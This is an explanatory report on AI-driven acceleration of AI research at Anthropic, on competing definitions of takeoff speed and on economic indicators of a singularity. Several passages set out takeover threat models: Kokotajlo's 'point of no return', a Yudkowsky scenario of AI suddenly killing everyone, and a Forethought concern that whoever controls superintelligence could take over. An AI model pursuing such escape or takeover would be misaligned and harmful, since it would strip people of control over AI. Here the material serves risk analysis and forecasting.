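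Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model that tends to overrate AI's role would inflate the whole index. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself, but only if any such bias was the same on both dates.

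Whether Anthropic has passed the crossover depends on which level counts as AI doing the work. By August, Anthropic had passed it if AL3 is enough, was about halfway there if AI has to lead, and hadn't started if AI has to work alone. In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern". That system falls somewhere in the middle of this scale, because it carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

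### Why a larger share need not mean faster progress

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day, and AI now writes 80% of the code. The engineer might write 20 lines and AI the other 80, so the total hasn't changed. Or the engineer might still write 100 lines while AI adds 400, so the total is five times as high. AI's share is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much faster the work is going.

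The total is a limited measure, since the rest of the job may not have sped up. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it in practice, with human review of code becoming a new bottleneck.

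Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used similar reasoning to argue that the real gain is large. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding was half the job, then faster coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so the proportions can't have been that strictly fixed. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His argument holds only if the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reply was that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

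Researchers' own estimates are even higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People can misjudge how much AI helps them. As Cunningham and colleagues note, an influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive, and technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

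Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic gives an example of such extra work from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer, because nobody would otherwise have spent four years on them.

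### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to check whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score. Past data suggest that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When r is 1, the loop speeds itself up only if research output at least doubles over those 4.5 points, or grows by at least roughly 15% per point.

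Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose 9% per point. This is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They think even 9% is too high, because staff probably overestimate the gain and because research needs more than human labour, but they expect the figure to rise as models improve.

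The comparison depends heavily on r. With the highest estimate in the table above, r = 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the same 9% would exceed it. A smaller, twofold gain in productivity would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in both cases. Plausible changes to the inputs can therefore reverse the answer, so the method seems more useful than the result.

### The test of a twofold acceleration

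Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold based on speed instead of share. The threshold, called "dramatic acceleration", is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled and stayed there. Anthropic didn't consider it met in September 2026. Its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 then put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

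METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on 11 weeks of access to staff, training data and the results of unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models, as measured by the company's index of test results, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that, in METR's overall judgment, the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

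METR's figure is higher than the earlier 1.7 in Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model because METR includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying rate.

METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that a burst of spending on computers might explain one of the early signs, and that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough for a large acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though METR calls that number uncertain. AI did this mainly by assisting people, and METR found that it couldn't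 yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has already been crossed. The data alone can't settle this, because the estimate of 1.9 is so close to 2 and the interval around it is so wide. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply, in which he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

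METR itself points out weaknesses in the figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Naam found that OpenAI's agents were improving more slowly at such work than METR's chart suggested. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter higher, the figure falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had criticised the fact that knowledge of this subject depends on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR had far better access than that, but readers still can't check much of what it saw.

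METR's numbers also give a rough check on whether the crossover has happened. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. That is 38% of current progress, so people would still be responsible for most of it. At the top of METR's range, where the pace has tripled, AI's share would be 53%, so the crossover would already have happened. Neither percentage is simply related to the 80% of code that Claude writes or the 26% of work that it leads.

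A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, so METR's result doesn't contradict the finding that the feedback is that weak. Suppose that every 1% of extra progress leads, through better AI, to a further 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so progress settles at twice its old speed and stays there as long as staff and computing keep growing as before. The 9% per point in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation corresponds to a feedback of about 0.56 instead of 0.5, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. The sum has no limit only if the feedback reaches 1.

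To show that the loop has reached that point, an observer would need to see the pace still rising after accounting for every increase in staff, chips and spending. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the assessment and aren't confident in the conclusion. A single average for the year since October 2025 can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end.

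## When does an AI takeoff begin, and how is its speed defined?

METR's assessment of Anthropic compared the pace of AI progress in two periods, but people who argue about takeoff mostly want to know how long the whole transition will take. To answer that, they have to choose a start, an end and a way to measure the time between them. Most definitions of the singularity identify only a single moment, which can be given a date but isn't enough to calculate a speed.

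The definition of the starting point and the measure of time can each change how fast a takeoff appears. Suppose two forecasters agree on everything that will happen, but one applies the label "AGI" to a weaker system. That forecaster will predict an earlier AGI and a longer takeoff, because AI will have further to go before it becomes superintelligent. Similarly, if world output doubled every year for five years, those five calendar years would contain as many doublings as 117 years of 3% annual growth. AI Impacts says the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

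### Counting from human-level AI

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary for describing takeoffs. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 guide for a reading group on the book, Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and ends when a machine is radically superintelligent. He measures its speed in calendar time. A *fast* takeoff lasts minutes to days, a *moderate* one months or years, and a *slow* one decades or centuries. The categories leave a gap between days and months, so they don't cover a takeoff of three weeks.

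*AI Takeoff*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. An eight-month takeoff would be hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Both of Bostrom's endpoints are also imprecise. The start is hard to date because AI systems reach human level at different tasks decades apart. For the end, Bostrom distinguishes a machine that far exceeds individual people from one that far exceeds all of humanity working together. If a machine passed the first level within a month and the second after 20 years, its takeoff could be classed as moderate or slow, depending on which level marks the end.

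He modelled the speed with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to improve. If the effort quadruples and the difficulty doubles, intelligence rises twice as fast. Bostrom expected effort to increase after AI reached human level, first because this would attract money and then because AI would do more of the work. The difficulty might fall, for example because a machine that could read would quickly absorb the internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

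A participant in Grace's reading group objected that a machine would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This seems right in hindsight. Language models read a large part of the internet during training, while they were still far below human level at many tasks, so they had already made that gain before the point from which Bostrom measures takeoff.

### Counting doublings of world output

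Bostrom's measure of takeoff speed leaves out what weaker AI does before the takeoff begins. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the disagreement about takeoff speed is mostly about this earlier period. In 2018 he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

If output takes d years to double, it grows by 2^(1/d) − 1 a year.

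| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff therefore requires growth averaging 19% a year for four years before output doubles in a single year. The world economy has never grown that fast. The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any four years that included a one-year doubling would double output too, as long as the economy didn't shrink in the other three.

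A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could still be very fast by ordinary standards. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he gives a schedule in which output doubles over the ten years to 2035, the five years to 2040, the two years to 2042 and the one year to 2043. This counts as slow because output more than doubles in the four years from 2038 to 2042, before it doubles in a single year. But annual growth still rises from about 7% to 100% in eight years.

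The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that a slow takeoff is in one sense faster than a fast one. For the same arrival date of powerful AI, gradual improvement makes AI more capable at every earlier moment than a sudden jump at the end would.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and a somewhat worse AGI would have nearly as big an impact. Large economic effects should therefore come before AGI. He considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have almost no technology, so an AI slightly worse than AGI might also be of little use. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas AI companies will try to make their systems useful at every stage.

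The result of his test can depend on a small difference in growth rates. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI could improve gradually and still add little to world output until it was about to transform the economy. In a reply, someone who is evidently Christiano describes a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that human output grows by 3% a year:

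- If AI output triples every year, total output grows about 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow.
- If AI output quadruples every year, total output grows only about 1.7-fold in those four years, so takeoff is fast.

In that reply, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on histories close to the boundary between fast and slow. He expects humans and AI to make each other more productive, which would make some growth happen earlier and takeoff slower. Another participant thinks this effect is negligible. Christiano also expects that different reasonable measures of output could give different results, depending on how AI research is valued.

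### Counting the tasks AI can do

Even if AI becomes very capable, world output might stay flat because governments restrict AI or companies are slow to adopt it. Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds therefore measures takeoff by capability rather than output, from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to when it can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that "can" means AI is capable enough in theory, although companies may still need to adapt it to each job.

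Davidson calculates the interval using *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. He estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, then divides that by how fast effective compute is growing, with both measured in powers of ten.

| Case | Increase needed | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
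|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10^1 | 10^2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 10^3.5 | 10^1.3 | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 10^8 | 10^0.5 | 16 years |

Davidson estimated that, if AGI arrives by 2100, there is about a 10% chance that the interval would be under three months, 25% under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten years. He described these figures as still in flux.

Davidson acknowledged the objection that 20% of cognitive tasks is an arbitrary starting point. The measured length of takeoff also depends on which tasks are counted. He expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it should be able to do more than 20% of AI research and already be speeding up its own development. Measuring from 20% to 100% of AI research therefore gives a longer interval. He puts a 10% chance on that interval lasting less than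 a year, compared with a 10% chance of less than three months when all cognitive tasks are counted.

There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks to measure AI against. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers only work that AI did at one company, whereas Davidson's criterion concerns what AI could do across the economy.

AI could also meet Davidson's final criterion long before it changed most workplaces. *My AI Opinions*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten.

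### Counting from inside the laboratory

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, measures takeoff by milestones in AI companies' own research. Takeoff starts with an *automated coder*, an AI system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Later milestones include AI that can do all of the company's research and, finally, superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group released in 2025, AI gets from the coding milestone to superintelligence in less than a year, by the end of 2027. In September 2025 Kokotajlo gave a later date, arguing that AGI could arrive by 2029. A later date doesn't imply a slower takeoff, because the start and end may both come later.

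The automated coder milestone is stricter than having AI write a large share of a company's code, such as the 80% that Claude writes at Anthropic. A company would reach the milestone only if AI could replace all of its programmers.

Forethought, a research organisation, distinguished three types of intelligence explosion in 2025, according to which parts of AI development feed back on themselves:

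- In a **software** explosion, AI improves algorithms and training methods.
- In an **AI-technology** explosion, it also improves the design of chips.
- In a **full-stack** explosion, it also expands the production of chips.

A software explosion could happen in one company's existing data centres, so an observer watching chip factories would miss it. A full-stack explosion would need new factories and power stations, which many people outside the AI companies would see being built.

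The types also run at different speeds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a later Forethought paper, uses the term *generation time* for the time AI progress takes to go once around the feedback loop. Developers can change software within weeks, but a new chip factory takes years to build. If a software generation could never take less than a month, there would be at most twelve generations in a year, and AI's ability would still be finite at the end of that year, however much each generation improved on the last. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. The paper suggests that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

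Observers can also measure the time between generations of AI. If a company took twelve months to produce one generation, eight for the next and five for the one after, its development loop would be getting faster. If the time then stayed at five months, progress could still be rapid, but any further speed-up would have to come from larger gains per generation.

### One history, three speeds

In a hypothetical history, world output grows by 20% a year from 2034 to 2040 and then more than doubles during 2040.

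| January | Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | World output (2030 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 100 |
| 2034 | 50% | 131 |
| 2038 | 80% | 271 |
| 2040 | 100% | 391 |
| 2041 | 100% | 820 |

AI reaches human level on 1 January 2040 and becomes radically superintelligent five days later.

Bostrom would call this a fast takeoff because AI went from human level to superintelligence within days. Christiano would call it slow because output doubled over the four years to January 2038, before it first doubled within a single year in 2040. Davidson's interval is ten years, more than three times his median estimate. People using these definitions could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast.

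Now suppose that governments had kept AI out of nearly all workplaces until 2040. Output would have grown by 3% a year and reached only 134 by then. If it still doubled during 2040, the delay would have turned a slow takeoff into a fast one by Christiano's definition. Bostrom's and Davidson's readings would stay the same, because AI would have improved on the same dates.

### One system or the whole economy?

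Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match everyone else's combined capacity. An observer would have to look for a takeoff inside the leading project if Yudkowsky is right, but it should be visible across the economy if Hanson is.

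Grace illustrates the difficulty with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves them about 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. Almost everything else that Google's staff use, from food to electricity, comes from outside the company. To drive most of its own progress, Google would have to supply far more of what its staff need.

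To detect the takeoff Yudkowsky expects, an observer would therefore measure how much of a project's progress comes from its own products, and how far ahead of its rivals it is. World output could be useless for this. In the debate with Christiano that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes, Yudkowsky said he expected the world economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. No one would then be alive to apply Christiano's test, which would classify this as a fast takeoff at most.

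### The point of no return

People worried about AI risk may care less about how fast AI improves than about how long they have to act. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the decisive moment as the *point of no return*, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples in which this happens before AI controls the world:

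- A company has built a superhuman AI system but hasn't released it. Nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals, and competitors will soon build their own, with too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development, although safety research is falling behind.
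- AI is good at little except persuasion, but people have used it to make politics so tribal that governments and AI companies no longer take warnings seriously.

In the invented history above, businesses might depend on AI so heavily by 2036 that no government could restrict it. The point of no return would then come two years before the end of the first four-year doubling and four years before human-level AI.

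Kokotajlo compares this with European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't grow much faster until around 1850. Anyone waiting for world growth to accelerate would have missed the decisive shift in power. He cautions against relying too heavily on the analogy. Christiano still expects output to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies could develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies. Those products could affect the economy before much better versions replaced them.

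Kokotajlo also thinks a better definition of slow takeoff would describe conditions before the point of no return. Takeoff would be slower to the extent that smaller failures had given warning, many people were worried about AI, several projects had similar capabilities, the leading systems differed from one another, and new technology had already made the world strange. These conditions matter directly to people trying to prevent a disaster, but they have no common unit, so a world with many warnings and only one leading project would be slow in one respect and fast in another.

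The point of no return is even harder to measure. Influence might disappear gradually, and Kokotajlo allows that the loss may already have begun. To date it, an observer would have to know what people could still have achieved if they had tried. The date also depends on whose influence counts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another paper from Forethought, lists the danger that whoever controls superintelligence could take over. In that case, a few people would keep enormous influence while nearly everyone else lost theirs.

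### Which starting points match a singularity?

The next table sets these accounts beside the definitions of the singularity.

| Account | Start | End | Clock | Nearest definition of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Radical superintelligence | Calendar time | Machines smarter than people, met soon after the start |
| Christiano | First four-year doubling of output, if takeoff is slow | First one-year doubling | Order of the doublings | Accelerating change, but with no matching threshold |
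| Davidson | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | Calendar time | None at the start; roughly human-level AI at the end |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Calendar time | None at the start; AI takes over its own development on the way |
| Forethought | A feedback loop begins to speed itself up | The loop can't get any faster | Time per generation | Intelligence explosion |
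| Kokotajlo | Point of no return | None | None | None |

Forethought's starting point is the closest match to a definition of the singularity, because it is the start of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's is close to Vinge's definition, but a machine that has only just reached human level has not yet surpassed it. People could still choose the experiments after coding is automated, so an automated coder need not mark the point at which AI begins to drive most progress. The point of no return resembles Sandberg's phase transition, but the world could look much the same for years after people had lost the ability to change its direction.

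None of these takeoffs starts at Vinge's prediction horizon. Forecasts could remain accurate while AI went from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to 50%, especially if the rate was steady. Saying that takeoff has begun because AI has passed 20% is a claim about automation, and it is consistent with believing that the singularity is decades away or will never come.

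## Would it show up in economic statistics?

If AI came to do most of the work in an economy, wages, profits and growth should all change. Governments already measure all three, so official statistics offer a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how intelligent a machine is.

An *economic singularity* is the point at which machines replace labour so fully that growth keeps speeding up. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, puts the threshold at growth of 20% a year, about ten times the usual American rate and close to the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling. Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Economic Singularity* instead uses the term for an upheaval in the labour market that could make ordinary employment unsustainable. Such an upheaval could happen without faster growth, for example if machines replaced workers but were only slightly cheaper.

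### How replacing labour could speed up growth

As long as machines need people to work with them, adding more machines helps less and less. If machines do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and part of that output pays for still more machines. Ignoring wear and tear,

growth of the machine stock = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines

Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output in machines, and each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year. If better designs double what each machine produces, the stock grows by 20% a year, and another doubling raises that to 40%. The growth rate keeps rising for as long as the designs keep improving.

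Economists distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, which Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* calls Type I and Type II, following a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. If the growth rate started at 2% and doubled every ten years, it would pass 20% after about 33 years and reach 64% after 50. Nordhaus's model produces a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the growth models with φ above 1.

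### The bottleneck argument

The main reason to doubt both kinds is that some tasks may still need people. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) suggests that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Amdahl's law, which limits how far faster coding can speed up AI research, also applies to the whole economy. If AI does half of the work instantly and for free, and people have to do the other half before or after it, output per hour doubles, and better AI can't raise it further. The limit is tenfold if people keep a tenth of the work and a hundredfold if they keep a hundredth, and it disappears only if they keep none.

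A doubling would still be an enormous change. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, and then the boost would end. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects these "weak links" to slow the acceleration. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but productivity has risen far less. American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years.

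The bottleneck can even hide nearly complete automation. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually almost no tasks are left for people, but growth is steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the few things that still need human work. This is a version of *Baumol's cost disease*, the tendency of slowly improving industries to take up a growing share of the economy.

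The opposite happens if buyers switch readily to whatever becomes cheap. Economists measure how readily they switch with the *elasticity of substitution*. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to everything else and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 5% more of it relative to other things, so its share of spending falls. With an elasticity of 1.25, they buy about 12.5% more, and its share rises. According to Nordhaus, the possibility of a singularity depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, both for what consumers buy and what companies use in production. Below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

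Nordhaus simulated an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, the number of workers is fixed and machines improve by 10% a year. Growth went off the top of his chart after about 70 years. In year 80 wages were rising by 200% a year, although workers' share of income was shrinking towards zero.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus used his model to list what the statistics should show if an economic singularity were approaching, and checked each prediction against American data.

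| What a singularity should bring | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest | Across up to 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, the share tended to fall slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
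| Capital gets cheaper, relative to wages, at a faster and faster rate | The yearly fall was 1.4% in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The amount of capital per unit of output rises rapidly | It fell in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
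| Wage growth speeds up | Wages grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

The productivity figure is for *multifactor productivity*, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Capital's share includes all income that isn't pay, such as profits, rent and interest.

Five of the seven tests were negative. For the other two, Nordhaus extended the trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. On the other trend, information capital wouldn't dominate within a century. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", but he called this tentative and hoped that others would repeat the tests.

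Counting information capital as a positive result seems generous, because nearly all the increase came before 1990. The share of information equipment alone fell from 4.5% to 3.7% between 1990 and 2012.

The dates also come from extending trends in a straight line. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share should rise faster as growth picks up, so if the model is right, a straight-line projection gives a date that is too late. The projection can't date a singularity at all if the rise in capital's share has nothing to do with computers, and Nordhaus says that nobody understands the rise well enough to link it to information technology.

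A more basic objection is that the tests cover only one route to a singularity. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model leaves out AI that speeds up its own development, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Negative results are therefore evidence against a slow takeover by ever cheaper computers, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also complained that Nordhaus relies on fairly little data from a short period and on a highly opinionated model of technological change.

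### A newer set of tests

Nordhaus published a revised version of his paper in 2021, with a somewhat different list of six indicators. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since turned the idea into a regularly updated scoreboard. *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six and adds others, including interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

The lab dropped capital per unit of output as an indicator because it could move in either direction. The ratio might rise at first, if companies built many data centres before these produced much, but it would fall once growth took off and each machine produced more. Nordhaus's negative result for this ratio, one of his five, may therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

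For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates what ordinary fluctuations would have produced afterwards, with the trend held flat from 2010. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
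| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; multifactor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of transformation. Six of the 12 indicators reached the mild or strong level, while only two or three would be expected to do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But some indicators overlap, since software counts towards two, and comparison with a flat trend means that an indicator can score highly just by continuing to rise as it did before. The lab describes both of its strong readings as continuations of a historical upward trend, and those trends began well before modern AI.

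Real interest rates are the most interesting of the mild indicators because they could rise before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. The lab's June edition still rated interest rates neutral. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing.

### What the figures for 2026 show

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rate varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Over four quarters productivity rose 2.1%, and since the end of 2019 it has risen by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

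That looks like an acceleration only because the years before 2019 were poor. Quartz (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947, so American productivity growth has roughly returned to its post-war average. The latest annual figures, in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), show growth slowing from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025. In an economy heading for a singularity, it should be rising.

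Economists disagree about whether AI's effects are visible in economic data yet. In early 2026 the government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, took this as a sign that the productivity take-off was now visible, because the economy had kept growing with far fewer new workers than first estimated. Fortune (2026) contrasts his view with that of another economist, Torsten Slok, who saw no trace of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation. Brynjolfsson's own lab still rated productivity growth neutral in July.

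Even a clear rise in productivity wouldn't prove that AI caused it. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that firms often keep more staff than they need through a downturn and cut the extra hours later, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Annual growth in labour input has been about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output has grown about as fast as before. Companies replacing workers with machines could explain this, but then growth in capital input should have sped up, and it slowed too.

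Capital's share of income gives the strongest signal. Workers in the nonfarm business sector received 53.0% of its output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) cites a broader measure from the *Wall Street Journal*, by which pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income, and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which they stay below half.

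The business figure gives a rough update of Nordhaus's projection. If workers get 53% and capital gets the other 47%, capital's share is 33 points short of his 80%. At 0.47 points a year, it would get there in 70 years, in the mid-2090s, almost the same date he found in 2015. But workers' share fell to 53% from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and extending that half-year's fall would give a date around 2050. Workers' share has also been falling for decades. GDN Online lists weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad among the causes, and AI only as a possible recent one.

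AI companies' spending has changed much more. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms made capital investments of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. They reason that firms would spend this much, and risk bankruptcy by doing so, only if they expected profits to match. They calculate that a boom large enough to justify the spending would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending reflects the companies' expectations, which could be wrong.

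Spending on AI also affects GDP directly, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that some economists credit this spending with half or more of American growth in 2025, while others think it contributed very little. The difference comes largely from imports. If a company spends $100 on servers, including $70 for foreign chips, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $30.

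In the latest detailed figures, generative AI was involved in only 5.7% of all working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, national output per hour would be about 1.4% higher, less than an ordinary year's growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites three more recent surveys, two of which found the share of people using AI at work rising towards 50% and one of which found it falling.

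### Why the statistics could lag or miss the change

Early figures are often wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, and later cut the estimate to 1.6%. In November 2026 the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026), and such a revision usually raises the productivity figure too. A real acceleration of one percentage point could therefore go unnoticed for several quarters.

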